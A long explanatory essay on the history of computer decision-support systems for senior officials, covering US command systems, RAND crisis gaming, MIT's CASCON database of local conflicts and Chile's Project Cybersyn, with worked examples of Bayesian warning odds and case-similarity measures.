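# Decision-support systems for senior policymakers, from the computers of the 1960s to AI crisis advisers

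## What decision support for senior officials means and where the idea came from

A decision-support system is a computer system that gives a person information, forecasts or options but leaves the decision to them. Companies use such systems to plan production or set prices. Since the 1960s, governments have tried to build them for senior officials, meaning heads of government, ministers, top military commanders and members of the councils that advise them. The hardest use is in a crisis, an unexpected situation that poses a serious threat and leaves little time to decide. Early systems ran on mainframe computers and teletypes, which are typewriters that exchange text over a wire. Language models now do some of the same work. These are AI systems, trained on text, that answer questions and write documents on request.

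The term "decision support system" is newer than the first such systems. Power, in *A Brief History of Decision Support Systems*, traces it to a 1971 article by Gorry and Scott Morton in a management journal. They argued that the business information systems of the day mostly served structured decisions, those with a known procedure, and they wanted a separate term for systems that help when the procedure is partial or missing. The decision whether to blockade an island is highly unstructured in this sense.

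Decision support differs from decision automation in leaving the choice to a person. *Decision Systems Redux* (Power, Heavin and Keenan, 2019) describes an automated system as one that applies rules to specified inputs and picks among predefined answers to a repetitive task, such as approving a loan or making a stock trade. In practice the boundary is less firm. Power recounts a field study of 56 systems by Steven Alter, who sorted them into seven types, from "file drawers" that only fetch data to "suggestion models" that produce one specific recommended decision. An official who gets a single recommendation and has two minutes to consider it still formally makes the decision, but has very little basis for making it.

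### Four services

Systems for people who decide on war and peace offer four services. Recall means finding earlier crises that resemble the present one and showing how they went. Researchers built CASCON, a database of past local wars, to do this. Warning means watching for signs of trouble in incoming data, such as radar signals or event data, which are news reports coded as records of who did what to whom, and when. Option generation means listing possible courses of action for the decision-maker to compare. Linking means connecting the people who have to decide, whether they sit in one building or in two hostile capitals.

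One machine may offer several of these services, but the evidence that it works differs for each. People can check a warning against what happened next, but they can't see how an option that no one took would have turned out.

Warning also has some simple mathematics behind it, and a 1968 proposal by Edwards, Phillips, Hays and Goodman, which Power and colleagues describe, sets out the division of labour between people and machine. People judged how much likelier each incoming report would be under one hypothesis than under another. The computer then combined those judgements by Bayes' theorem:

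odds after the reports = odds before × ratio for report 1 × ratio for report 2 × …

Suppose an attack follows in 1 of every 100 comparable weeks, so the odds start at 1 to 99. Three independent reports then come in, each three times as likely if an attack is coming as if it is not. Each report triples the odds, which rise to 27 to 99, a probability of about 21 per cent. The starting figure is the base rate, or how often something happens overall, before considering any warning signs. A minister who forgets it may think three alarming reports make an attack almost certain. In a large simulation experiment, human judges working with a computer combined information better than human operators alone, but the method still depends on people getting roughly right how much more likely each report is if an attack is coming.

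### Why senior officials are unusual users

Most research on decision support concerns people who use the computer themselves and make the same kind of decision many times. In 1966 Scott Morton had marketing and production managers use a 21-inch screen and a light pen for a regular task, planning the output of laundry equipment. Another 1960s program, JUDGE, handled the recurring task of dispatching aircraft to support ground troops, using experts' estimates of each target's value. Its decisions could be scored, and it beat the conventional method.

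J. C. R. Licklider's 1960 paper on "man-computer symbiosis" guided much later work in computing. Licklider expected the computer to weigh possible courses of action wherever the data could support "a formal statistical analysis", and left very improbable situations to people. The nuclear confrontations a president might face are such situations. If one ends peacefully, nobody can rerun it with different advice to find out whether the advice helped.

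Senior officials also have only minutes where a production manager has days, and they seldom use the computer themselves. They rely on action officers, the staff members who prepare papers and recommendations for them. Business executives worked in much the same way. Power notes that their first information systems, in the late 1970s, showed fixed screens that analysts prepared and maintained. Anyone judging these systems therefore has to find out who read the output, because a system can shape a decision without the decision-maker ever seeing it, and a president may praise a system that had no effect.

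Every system of this kind carries two risks, over-reliance and information overload. Over-reliance means following a machine's advice, or taking its lack of warnings as reassurance, more than its accuracy warrants. Information overload means receiving more information than one can weigh in the time available, which makes decisions worse. The management scholar Russell Ackoff warned of overload as early as 1967, and blamed it partly on designers who built information systems without first studying how the organisation made its decisions.

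### From air defence to the missile crisis

The American military came to the idea through air defence. SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, gathered data from a network of radar stations into large direction centres, where digital computers assisted human operators (Volmar 2019, *The Computer in the Garbage Can*). Power and colleagues cite an account by Jay Forrester, one of SAGE's builders, that describes about 35 control centres, each four storeys high and holding some 80,000 vacuum tubes. Power thinks SAGE was probably the first computerised decision-support system that worked mainly from data. In the late 1950s the Air Force began nearly two dozen "command and control systems", and Volmar finds that most of them descended from SAGE in some way.

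Civilian leaders wanted something less clearly defined than air defence, where the job was to spot aircraft and direct interceptors. During the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, President Kennedy and his advisers could not keep track of the troops or of events ashore. *The World Wide Military Command and Control System* (Pearson, 2000) describes how a task force under a retired general, Earle Partridge, proposed a National Military Command System that November, and how Defense Secretary Robert McNamara ordered it into operation in June 1962. The system was to link the president and the defence secretary to the forces through connected command posts, one in the Pentagon, one inside a mountain and one in the air.

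The planners then had to specify what information national leaders would need in a crisis, and they found that nobody knew. Eugene Fubini, the Pentagon's director of defence research, said that the system's design depended on a larger question: "What is the proper texture of a democratic government under stress?" Technicians nevertheless installed an IBM 1401 in the Joint Chiefs' operations area in the autumn of 1962, the first computer reserved for supporting command at the national level. They installed another at the backup site. Paul Tibbets, who directed the command centre, remarked that it did not yet handle enough data to justify automation. Within a few years, however, command centres were taking in more data than their staffs could sort.

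The Cuban missile crisis also came that autumn, and the trouble Pearson describes was overwhelmingly in the communications links. Kennedy could not tell South American leaders what he intended to do because the State Department's network had more traffic than it could carry. American ambassadors in several Latin American countries could not reach their own government. Because secure circuits were lacking, messages about the coming blockade went out in a form that the Soviets could intercept, and Moscow had almost certainly known about it for several hours by the time Kennedy announced it on television. White House officials who bypassed the chain of command to speak directly to ships' captains met deep resentment.

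In October 1962 McNamara responded with a directive creating the World Wide Military Command and Control System, or WWMCCS (pronounced "wimex"). On paper it joined every sensor, command post, computer and communications line into one system that served the president. Pearson calls it a "bureaucratic fiction" during its first years. The Joint Chiefs were responsible for it but had no money of their own, and the services kept buying what suited them. Software written for one make of computer would not run on another. DISA's *1960s*, a history page from the Defense Information Systems Agency, counts nearly 160 different computer systems at 81 locations and describes the whole as a loose federation.

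The Moscow hotline was far more modest. It only linked the American and Soviet governments, and it held no data and made no forecasts. Both governments had learned during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 how badly they needed such a link, and in June 1963 they agreed to set up a two-way cable circuit between their capitals. It opened on 30 August, according to the US Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA).

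An incident on 10 March 1964 shows what WWMCCS could do when it worked. An American RB-66 reconnaissance aircraft strayed into East Germany, and at 9:06 a.m. Washington time, allied radar operators lost it from their screens. The Pentagon's command centre had the news at 9:10. According to Pearson's reconstruction, all the main offices in Washington knew by 9:12 that Soviet fighters had shot the aircraft down and that three people had parachuted out. President Johnson asked which aircraft it was and demanded a full report by noon; the American commander in Europe delivered one by 11:15. Everyone agreed that the system had performed admirably, though all it had done was pass news up the chain of command and questions back down. Pearson does not mention it providing past cases or a list of options, and does not credit it with changing any decision.

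Johnson had a huge appetite for such news. He kept four telephones and two teletypes in his office, and during the Dominican crisis of 1965 he talked by direct line to an ambassador who was sheltering under a desk from gunfire. Many officers thought this was dangerous. They believed that when a president bypasses the chain of command, he loses its advice and the people at the bottom lose its guidance. Their objection was partly about their own standing, as Pearson says, but it also raises a problem with linking as a service, because a clearer view of one scene may tempt a leader to manage it.

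The links also kept failing. Late in the decade, Americans died on intelligence missions involving the ships *Liberty* and *Pueblo* and an EC-121 reconnaissance aircraft. DISA attributes the command failures in all three cases to the patchwork of separate subsystems.

McNamara's staff drew one useful lesson about design. Under the older method, the commander and a technical agency set every requirement in advance, and a contractor then built and delivered the whole system, as it would a missile. Commanders rarely spared their best officers to advise the builders, needs changed during construction, and the system was often out of date by the time it arrived. The Pentagon therefore turned to an "evolutionary" approach of building a core system, letting users work with it, and improving it in steps. This suited customers who could not say beforehand what they wanted, although Pearson says it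 caused a great many problems later.

### Time-sharing and the XRAY exercises

None of this let officials use a computer to think through a problem. In the early 1960s most users handed in a job and came back later for the printout, which was too slow for a crisis. Time-sharing made quick replies possible by switching one central computer rapidly among many terminals, giving each a brief slice of its time, so that every user seemed to have the machine to himself.

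RAND, a research organisation in California that worked closely with the Air Force, had one of the early services, called JOSS. Marks (1971), in *The JOSS Years*, dates its start to May 1963, with one typewriter console beside the computer and four in staff offices. By the end of 1970 between 500 and 600 people were using it, some at RAND and others at Air Force sites around the country. Its designers intended it for small numerical problems, but users soon found that they could also converse through it. Northrop (1967), in *Use of Multiple On-Line, Time-Shared Computer Consoles in Simulation and Gaming*, described how this worked once RAND had added files that every user could open. Each console was programmed to check certain files at intervals, so whatever one user wrote there reached the others, which made a crude real-time message system. RAND staff used it for war games, including a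 simulation made up entirely of diplomatic messages. Ordinary teletypes could serve as consoles, so a player could join from anywhere with a line. In one trial, five student officers ran a simulated air-control centre, but the fixed format of the message-entry device had no room for some of what they needed to report.

RAND already had many games to put on such a network. In a political game, teams representing national governments meet to discuss a crisis described in a scenario (Mandel, 2011, *Political Gaming and Foreign Policy Making during Crises*). American policymakers had played such games since the late 1950s at RAND, MIT, the Pentagon and the CIA. Averch and Lavin (1964), in *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, ran three by hand, on imaginary European crises of the late 1960s. They compared the players' decisions, the flow of information and escalation (steps that raise the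 level of threat or violence) with those in real crises.

The XRAY exercises brought the two lines of work together. *Computers and National Security* (Paxson, 1972) describes these political-military exercises, in which teams in different parts of the country played against a common scenario, connected by commercial teletype and a time-shared computer. The teams managed crises and did "posture planning", deciding what forces a country should build, keep or retire over the coming years. They no longer had to travel to the game, and the computer could do the players' calculations as well as carry their messages.

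Paxson cautiously concluded that computer-assisted gaming could have an important effect on real conflicts and on SALT, the arms-limitation talks then under way between Washington and Moscow, and that an offshoot of gaming that Paxson called "systems synthesis" might remove some of the deficiencies of systems analysis, the method of comparing the costs and benefits of alternatives that McNamara had made standard in the Pentagon. Both conclusions concern potential benefits. A team that plays a crisis well by teletype shows that the link works and that people will use it, but does not show that a president would decide better with it.

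In 1962, players in a RAND game called SAFE planned ten years of American and Soviet forces by hand, six times. In *A Retrospective Look at Some Strategy and Force Evaluation Games*, Brown and Paxson (1975) later compared the results with the forces the two countries actually built. SAFE was meant to orient its players, and nobody had offered it as a forecast. The results differed from reality partly because policies and technologies changed in ways no player foresaw, and partly because the imaginary governments built and scrapped weapons faster than real ones can. The game also gave players too few choices, a problem that more computing power would not have fixed.

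## CASCON, a database of past local wars for crisis planners

In the late 1960s, Lincoln Bloomfield, an MIT political scientist who had spent 11 years at the State Department, and his colleague Robert Beattie built the Computer-Aided System for Handling Information on Local Conflicts (CASCON) for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. It let officials look up choices made in past wars, including some that the designer of a game might never think of. *Computers and policy-making* (Bloomfield and Beattie, 1971) presented the system as an experiment. Experts coded each past conflict on hundreds of factors. An official could then code a new dispute in the same way and use the computer to find the past conflicts it resembled.

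"Local" conflicts were those between small powers, or between a small power and one major power. *A computer system to aid peacekeepers*, a January 1986 report in the Christian Science Monitor, traces the project to Bloomfield's belief, in the mid-1960s, that a nuclear confrontation would begin with a minor conflict that got out of control. The Nautilus Institute's *The Control of Local Conflict* (2012), a reissued volume of the agency's case studies, puts the rate of new outbreaks in less developed countries at one or two a year.

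### What was wrong with crisis policy

While developing the database, Bloomfield also ran political games at MIT, which gave him a low opinion of how Americans handled small wars. Bloomfield and Leiss summarised four of these games, the CONEX series of 1968 and 1969, in *Arms Control and Local Conflict*. In three of them, teams of six to eight scholars and experts played American policymakers facing trouble in the Caribbean, southern Africa or South Asia. With the Vietnam War in mind, the players were very reluctant to send troops. Once they had ruled that out, they gave the problem a much lower priority, and some dismissed political and economic measures as "fiddling".

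Bloomfield also criticized Americans for tending to worry when they could have been looking for alternatives, and for generally trying to control conflicts late, when fewer options remained. He thought they relied on the influence the United States already had instead of trying to create more, and sided with the anti-communist party almost automatically.

A database of past cases could plausibly help with some of this by giving an action officer a list of neglected measures early on. It couldn't help much with a minister who read the list and still thought everything short of using troops was trivial.

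In *International System and Foreign Policy Approaches*, Tanter (1971), a political scientist at the University of Michigan, gave two more reasons for storing records of past crises in a computer. Organisations often lose their knowledge of a crisis when the people who handled it leave. And people under intense, lasting stress tend to drop their newer, more complex ways of solving problems and go back to simpler ones. Tanter therefore wanted officials to have the alternatives on file before a crisis began.

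### Phases and factors

CASCON rests on a model of conflict that grew out of Bloomfield, Leiss and colleagues' *The Control of local conflict*, a 1967 study of limited war in developing regions. Amelia Leiss was another MIT researcher, and the model carries both their names. It divides a conflict into phases, which MIT's *Glossary of terms with special meaning in Cascon* defines as follows:

1. Dispute: the sides quarrel over something such as territory, resources or ideology, but neither is considering force.
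2. Conflict: at least one side considers or threatens military force, or shows that it is willing to use it, but has not yet done so.
3. Hostilities: at least one side is using significant organised military force.
4. Post-hostilities conflict: the fighting has ended but the conflict, in the sense of phase 2, continues.
5. Post-hostilities dispute: only the original quarrel remains.

A settlement ends the dispute and closes the case. "Conflict" thus has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech, and a crisis would usually fall near the threshold between phases 2 and 3. The glossary also calls the side that wants to keep things as they were "status quo" and the side that wants to change them "non-status quo", whatever their ideologies. These labels fit Bloomfield's complaint about automatic side-taking.

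Within each phase, factors push the situation towards violence or away from it. A factor may be an event, a relationship, a perception or a leader's personality. Bloomfield and Moulton (1999) explain in *Bloomfield-Leiss Dynamic Phase Model of Conflict* that researchers took specific facts that had influenced past conflicts, grouped them, and restated them in general terms so that users could compare cases. *Category U* (Bloomfield and Moulton, 1999) lists the factors concerning international organisations and world opinion, which in the dispute phase include "World opinion favors 'status quo' cause" and "Regional security organization's action is weak". Other groups cover great-power involvement, military strategy, ethnic relations, economics and internal politics.

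Coders gave each factor one of nine codes. *CASCON Project* (Bloomfield and Beattie, 1984), an archived version of the data for 1945 to 1969 with about 500 factors for each conflict, sets out these codes. A factor could be absent, be present without influence, or push towards or away from violence a little, somewhat or much. The ninth code meant that the coder had no information. Coders applied the factors only to the first three phases, so the database has much more detail on how wars start than on how they wind down.

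### A session at the computer

An action officer watching a border quarrel between two small states must first decide which phase it has reached. Bloomfield and Moulton (1999), in *Identifying Phases and Phase Dates*, advise users to start with the present and work backwards. If one government has begun to threaten force, the case is in phase 2, and the officer looks for the date of the first threat. The officer then codes each factor.

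This first step has some value because "no information" and "not present" are separate codes, so an officer who doesn't know whether a regional organisation has acted can't treat the answer as no by default. The computer can then list the factors the officer couldn't code, and the officer can use that list to decide what to ask the embassies and intelligence agencies. This is probably the least disputable service CASCON offered, since it doesn't depend on any theory of why wars resemble one another, although it does depend on CASCON including the right factors.

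Next the officer asks for similar cases, and the computer compares the codings and shows which past conflicts are closest. It also prints measures that might reduce the violence. Under the model, a measure helps if it weakens a factor that pushes towards violence or strengthens one that pushes away from it, and some factors are themselves steps that somebody can take. For the hostilities phase, Bloomfield and Moulton's list includes a UN body that reports from the scene and helps negotiations, a UN peacekeeping force, and an offer of mediation from a regional organisation. The officer still has to judge whether any of these would work this time, and whether either side would accept it.

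MIT's *Instructor's Guide to Teaching with CASCON* allots five class sessions to a student's project on a single conflict. A planning staff following a dispute over several months would have time for that work, but a president's advisers with only an afternoon would need someone to have coded the case beforehand.

### Measuring similarity

Bloomfield and Beattie used three statistics to compare cases. Information measures how much the coder knows about a case, comparability measures how much the known factors in two cases overlap, and distance measures how differently those shared factors behave. A user needs all three because a short distance means little on its own. Two wars may match perfectly on the only four factors coded for both but differ on hundreds of others.

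In a simplified version of the distance calculation, each code has a number, from +3 for much influence towards violence, through 0 for none, to −3 for much influence away from it. The distance between two cases is the average gap between their numbers on the factors they share. The factors below come from the real list, but the codings are invented.

| Shared factor | New dispute | Past case A | Gap |
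|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo side concerned with world reaction | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Non-status quo side concerned with world reaction | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Regional security organisation's action is weak | +2 | +3 | 1 |
| World opinion favours the non-status quo cause | +2 | −2 | 4 |

The gaps add up to 6, so the average distance is 1.5 on a scale that runs to 6. Most of the total comes from the last row. Foreign sympathy encourages the challenger to fight in the new dispute, but in case A it had the opposite effect, persuading the defender to make concessions. A program that checked only whether each factor was present would have rated the two cases identical.

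The choice of formula also matters. Suppose a second past case, B, differs from the new dispute by 2 points on all four factors. Its average distance is 2.0, so case A looks closer. Many statisticians would square the gaps before averaging them, which gives large differences more weight. Case A then scores 4.5 and case B scores 4.0, making B the better precedent. Neither formula is wrong, and the history of the three conflicts can't show whether one large difference should count for more than several smaller ones.

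### When coders disagree

The accuracy of the distance depends on the codings, and two experts may code the same war differently. In a hypothetical case, they disagree one time in ten on whether a factor was present and one time in twenty on the direction of its effect.

Coders disagree about the presence of one factor in ten, but this affects a larger share of the factors in a comparison, because comparing two cases requires two codings of each factor. If disagreements are independent, the chance that a second coder would confirm both codings is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. For nearly one factor in five, the second coder would change at least one of the codings. These changes alter which factors the two cases share, and therefore which factors are used to calculate the distance between them.

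Each disagreement about direction has a larger effect. If a second coder decided that world opinion in case A had pushed towards violence as strongly as in the new dispute, the gap of 4 would vanish and the distance would fall from 1.5 to 0.5. The effect shrinks when the cases share more factors. If one in twenty of 200 shared factors were reversed, and each of those 10 reversals moved a gap by 4 points in the same direction, the average gap would shift by 0.2. That would be unlikely to make a close match look remote, but it could easily reorder the five nearest cases.

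So a list of the nearest cases is more trustworthy as a group than in its exact order. An officer could reasonably read all five histories, but the codings are not good enough to justify telling a minister that the dispute is "most like" the one at the top.

### Whose judgement comes out

Bloomfield and Beattie said that CASCON helped an official's memory and imagination and did not replace judgement. That is formally right, since the computer chose nothing, but a sceptic can reply that the system relied on judgement at every stage. Experts decided which factors to list and how each had worked in each war, and the official then judged the new dispute in the same terms. The computer turned these opinions into a number, which can look more objective than the opinions behind it.

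Research on analogy supports the sceptic. Falkenhainer (1990) points out that the similarity of icicles, ice cubes, knives and spoons depends on the context of the comparison. An icicle matches a knife if the descriptions call both hard and pointed, so whoever writes the descriptions has done much of the matching before any computer compares them. If one CASCON user coded a foreign leader's speech as a threat of force and another treated it as bluster, they would get different precedents.

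Agreement among experts does not remove the problem, because they may share a bias. In the CONEX games, run by the same research group in the same years, seven similarly composed teams of American experts reacted to quite different imaginary crises in virtually identical ways. Bloomfield attributed this to the mood after Vietnam. If experts with that outlook had coded a past intervention, they might well have agreed that outside troops made the violence worse, and a high rate of agreement would not show whether they had learned this from the case or already believed it.

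Hindsight may add to the effect. Unlike an officer coding a live dispute, the experts knew how all the past conflicts had ended, and it's easier to see that a border incident pushed towards war when one knows that war followed.

A good reply to these objections is that officials reason from history anyway. A minister who calls a dispute another Korea has also selected some features and ignored others, usually without listing them. CASCON made the user write them down. A colleague could then change a coding they disagreed with and see whether the supposed precedent still matched. The later version described in *Managing International Conflict* (Bloomfield and Moulton, 1997) also let users make their own groups of cases and factors. This helps users test an analogy, but it is equally useful to someone who wants to adjust the groups until a favourite analogy appears to be the best match.

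On balance, the claim about memory holds up well. The claim about imagination is harder to accept in full, because the computer could suggest only what its developers had stored. It would help a tired officer in a hurry by recalling measures that others had thought of, but it would still match a new kind of dispute to old wars.

### Could anyone plan for the next crisis?

Some strategists doubted that planning for crises was worthwhile. Tanter quotes G. A. Morgan, who considered the number of possible crises "virtually infinite" and questioned whether planning for even the moderately likely ones was a good use of resources. The scholars Klaus Knorr and Oskar Morgenstern thought intense conflicts were essentially unpredictable. Tanter replied that nobody can say when an earthquake will strike, yet places that have them often prepare routines for treating the injured and for communicating when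 the normal channels fail.

The comparison is fair but limited. Earthquakes injure people in much the same way each time, and a hostile government, unlike an earthquake, may change its behaviour in response to preparations.

Tanter's own project, the Computer Aided Conflict Information System, was meant to supplement CASCON with conflicts that involved more than one major power. It would store strategies and how often each had succeeded or failed, and users could apply a different policy to an old case and see a simulated outcome. Tanter also planned to offer several models of conflict, where CASCON had one. DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that paid for Tanter's work, later funded a related search of past American crises. By the 1980s computer scientists were treating the recall of past cases as a general method. *A Computer Model of Case-Based Reasoning in Problem Solving* (Simpson,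 1985) applied it to mediating disputes.

A record of successes and failures needs far more cases than CASCON had. Brecke (1996), in *Conflict Alert Systems and Conflict Prevention*, argued that decision-makers are much more likely to act on a warning if it comes with a probability, such as a statement that 88 per cent of similar situations led to war within a year. CASCON eventually held 85 conflicts, but only a handful are likely to closely resemble any new dispute. If four of the five closest matches led to fighting, the official has learned something about those five, but "80 per cent" would be a very unreliable forecast for the new dispute. CASCON also lacks the disputes that died down before any historian took an interest, and without them nobody can work out how often disputes lead to fighting. Brecke also remarked that anyone can quickly draw up a list of warning signs (one Soviet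 list had about 700), but that it is hard to persuade others that it predicts better than theirs.

### From planning tool to teaching tool

The closest CASCON came to a trial with policymakers was the fourth CONEX game, on 17–19 September 1969. Experts played the part of officials in an imaginary South Asian crisis and sent their messages by computer. Bloomfield used CASCON as the experimental condition, briefed the players on it the afternoon before, and made two teams as similar as he could. With so few teams, a difference in their decisions could have come from the players as easily as from the database. Bloomfield also acknowledged wide dispute over whether such games predict how governments behave.

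From 1974 the database ran on a large MIT computer, and by January 1986 it had grown to more than 60 small wars, with about 500 pieces of information on each. The comparison function meant that users didn't have to read them all. According to The Christian Science Monitor, Bloomfield had designed the database to teach both students and State Department officials how small conflicts escalate, and he called it a "little historian". A floppy-disk version, due within months, was to add the Falklands, Grenada and El Salvador.

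Two years later CASCON won an award for distinguished software in political science. By the late 1990s it had 85 cases and a new name, the Computer-Aided System for Analyzing Conflict, and it came with a textbook by Bloomfield and Allen Moulton, an MIT research scientist. MIT's guide recommends it to teachers for the middle of a semester, "when a course may need livening up". Students pick a conflict, such as East Timor's struggle for independence or the war between Athens and Sparta, code it, and run the comparison. They then draw conclusions about the likelihood of escalation and may recommend measures to reduce it. The method's weaknesses do little harm in the classroom, because nobody acts on the results and a student who finds that the precedents change with the codings learns something about historical analogy.

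There is little evidence that governments used CASCON. The textbook's chapter on CASCON's history has sections headed "The U.S. Government Flirts With Cascon" and "The United Nations Takes the Plunge", followed by one on "Renewed Professional Interest". The publisher's synopsis on Blackwell's page for *Managing International Conflict* says both the US government and the UN tested the software. *Lincoln P. Bloomfield, 93; helped create tools to contain conflict* (Marquard, 2013), an obituary in the Boston Globe, says the database assisted American and foreign diplomatic staffs. None of these accounts names a crisis in which an official consulted CASCON, or a decision that changed because of it.

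Bloomfield had a better chance than most inventors to show senior officials his system, because in 1979 he joined President Carter's National Security Council staff for a year as director of global issues. Marquard and MIT News both record the appointment, but neither connects it with CASCON. The UN opened an office to provide early warning in 1987 and closed it in a reorganisation in 1993, though other departments took over its functions. In 1996 Brecke surveyed the field and found no complete early-warning system for conflicts anywhere. When analysts did send alerts up the chain of command, senior officials often took no action because they were busy with an existing crisis.

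## Chile's operations room and Egypt's cabinet information centre

Two governments outside the superpowers built systems for ministers who had more information than they could read. In Chile, Project Cybersyn (1971–73) used software to filter out routine factory figures so that senior officials would see only the exceptions. In Egypt, a cabinet programme that began in 1985 started from questions ministers already faced and gathered the information needed to answer them. Both systems dealt with the economy rather than war, but Chile's was also operating during a strike that threatened the government's survival.

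### Why Chile wanted the system

Salvador Allende, a socialist, won Chile's presidency in 1970 and set out to bring the largest industries under state control by legal means. By the end of 1971 the state had taken over the major mining firms and 68 other companies. Medina's history *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación* (2014, first published in English in 2006) describes how quickly the state sector became unmanageable. Workers seized some factories themselves, and fewer than a quarter of the firms taken over in the first year had been on the government's list. The coalition parties divided the management jobs equally among themselves, whether or not they had enough competent people, and some workers refused to listen to managers from rival parties.

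Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer, held the third-highest post at Corfo, the state development agency that ran the nationalised firms. In July 1971 he wrote to Stafford Beer, a British consultant who applied cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, to management. Beer came to Santiago that November and explained his plan to President Salvador Allende. Allende had trained as a pathologist and easily followed Beer's comparisons with the nervous system. When Beer reached the top level of his diagram, which he had reserved for the president, Allende said, "At last, the people." Allende also insisted that the system be decentralised and give workers a part in running it.

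### How the filter was meant to work

In Beer's design, each level of an organisation solves the problems it can and passes up only the rest. Cybersyn had four parts to make this possible. Cybernet, a network of telex machines, linked the firms to Corfo. The Cyberstride software checked their figures. CHECO was a computer model of the economy on which officials could try out policies. The operations room was where they would see the results and decide what to do.

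The project could use only one mainframe computer, and had to move to a less busy one when delays passed 48 hours. Telex machines were easier to get. According to Medina's essay *Project Cybersyn*, adapted from her 2011 book, the state telecommunications company had 400 in storage that the previous government had bought but never installed. Beer described real-time control in his early reports, but each firm sent its figures only once a day.

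Engineers visited the plants and picked about five indicators for each, such as output, raw materials or the share of workers absent, which Beer treated as a measure of "social unease". Beer, in *Brain of the Firm*, describes comparing three values of an indicator: the actual figure, the capability (what is achievable now with existing resources) and the potential (what would be achievable with investment). They give two ratios:

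productivity = actual ÷ capability

latency = capability ÷ potential

Suppose a mill weaves 60 rolls of cloth a day, could weave 80 with its present looms and staff, and could weave 100 with one more loom. Its productivity is 60/80, or 0.75, and its latency is 80/100, or 0.80. The mill's managers deal with low productivity, and investment planners deal with low latency. Because these ratios have no units, the same program could check a cement works and a shoe factory.

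Cyberstride compared each new figure with the plant's earlier ones, using a Bayesian forecasting method to distinguish a one-day oddity from a lasting change or the start of a trend. In a simplified example, attendance at a mill averages 92 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2 points. One day it falls to 85. If that was an oddity, the next figure should be near 92, and if the drop is lasting, it should be near 85. The next day's figure is 86, which on a normal bell curve is about 80 times as likely after a lasting drop as after an oddity. If the two explanations were equally likely before that figure arrived, the odds of a lasting drop are now about 80 to 1. Edwards and colleagues had proposed the same multiplication of odds in 1968, but their ratios came from human judgement, while Cyberstride's came from past data.

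Under Beer's design, an alert went first to the firm's manager, who had a fixed time to solve the problem. If the time ran out, the alert went to the committee for that industry, then to Corfo's general management, and then to the senior officials in the operations room. Beer called setting these time limits "designing freedom", because a longer limit gave the manager more independence.

Such a filter still needs careful tuning. By May 1973 more than 100 enterprises had joined the system to some degree. With five indicators each, they would send at least 500 figures a day. If the software flagged the most unusual 5 per cent of normal readings, officials would face about 25 false alarms a day. Flagging only 1 per cent would cut that to five, but the software would be slower to catch a real problem that began small.

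### The truckers' strike

In October 1972 an association of 40,000 truck owners went on strike over plans for a rival state haulage body. Shopkeepers, bank employees and professional associations joined them, and the strike threatened to halt the distribution of food and fuel. Flores set up an emergency centre where Cybersyn staff and high-ranking officials read about 2,000 telexes a day. Some 20 machines ran at once in the command centre at Corfo, and Beer remembered the noise as "indescribable". From these messages, the government learned which roads were open, where its trucks were, and who was short of fuel or raw materials. Gustavo Silva, Corfo's head of energy, told Medina that the network let the government coordinate its 200 loyal trucks against the strike.

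The network clearly changed decisions, though they were decisions about where to send trucks and supplies. Medina concludes that it helped the government survive. *Project Cybersyn* (2022), a web page of notes on her book, gives it less credit. According to the notes, the government's response to the strike seems to have used neither the software nor the operations room, the main advantage of telex over the telephone was that it left a written record, and telegrams would have worked as well. The strike ended when Allende made political concessions and brought military officers into his cabinet, so at most the network gave him more time and a stronger bargaining position. This lower estimate seems fairer, because much of the testimony comes from people who ran the network, and nobody knows how well they would have managed those 200 trucks by telephone.

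The strike also exposed a gap in the model behind the software. Beer explains that the team had mapped the economy by ownership, so the parts to be managed were the state's factories. Distribution appeared only as the link between industry and the public, which private truck owners largely controlled. A program tracking factory output could have shown that a mill was running short of cotton, but not that strikers had blocked the road. Beer later proposed adding commerce and local communities to the model as parts with their own management. His colleagues used the idea in their thinking and discussions, but it did not change how the ministry was organised.

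After October the government extended the telex network to ministries and the Central Bank, but it did not extend the software in the same way. During the strike, people had filtered the messages themselves by reading them. Beer, who had designed the system's filter, concluded that instant communication brings large gains even when the filtering is fairly crude.

### What reached the president

After the strike, staff at Corfo began to condense reports from the whole country into a daily bulletin with charts of production, transport and trouble spots. A messenger carried it to the presidential palace. The data were a few days old, but earlier economic statistics had taken six months to arrive. The bulletins continued until September 1973. Medina considers them a real advance, though she does not link any of Allende's decisions to them.

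The software did much less. It produced its first printout in March 1972, and Beer was jubilant. But staff had trouble getting factory managers to send their figures every day, and the results came back late. The *Project Cybersyn* notes judge that the delays defeated the purpose of catching problems early, and that managers had little reason to keep sending figures because they got so little from the system. The team blamed the disappointing results of CHECO's first trials on out-of-date statistics, and the model never left the experimental stage.

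The operations room, the part most people have seen in photographs, had seven chairs in a circle facing screens on the walls. Officials could call up information by pressing large buttons with the palm of the hand. The screens showed slides, and graphic designers drew every chart by hand. The team finished a prototype at the end of December 1972. Beer spent 10 January supervising changes to a screen for the economic model, which was not animating properly. He wrote that the room existed and "only the linkages remained to be made", but it never went into operation.

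On 8 September 1973, Allende asked for the room to be moved to the palace. Medina calls his reasons unclear, although the notes on her book suggest he wanted to be closer to the centre of the telex network. Three days later the armed forces overthrew him. Officers tried to understand the system, failed, and had the room taken apart.

### Big Brother or a showpiece

Some critics thought Cybersyn would give the government too much power. In January 1973 the Chilean weekly *Ercilla* ran an article headed "Mr Beer's Big Brother", and the right-wing magazine *Qué Pasa* told readers that the government was controlling them by computer. *New Scientist* and another British magazine, *Science for People*, also found Cybersyn too centralised. Herb Grosch, an American computing expert who had advised Chile's previous government, objected to the idea just as strongly but did not believe the system worked,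 because he thought no team could build a new model on that scale in a few months with the equipment Chile had.

Beer replied to the first group that the design protected local independence. Managers had time to deal with their own problems, and workers were to help build the model of their own plant because nobody knew it better. He also wanted workers' committees to use the operations room, where large buttons made typing unnecessary.

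Little of this happened in practice. Medina found that engineers often talked down to workers or dealt only with managers, and that most workers never learned of the system. In at least one exception, workers at Mademsa, a maker of electrical equipment, used the figures to argue for bonuses, but the factory dropped the system when the manager who supported it left. The time limit was not observed either. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, recalled that his office sent results straight to Corfo without telling the firm's manager. According to the notes, which cite Medina's later book, staff instead alerted the firm and Corfo simultaneously. On either account, the manager did not get the head start that was supposed to protect him.

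In April 1973 Beer warned that separate pieces of his invention could become instruments of oppression if an old system of government took them over. That year the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited him to build something similar.

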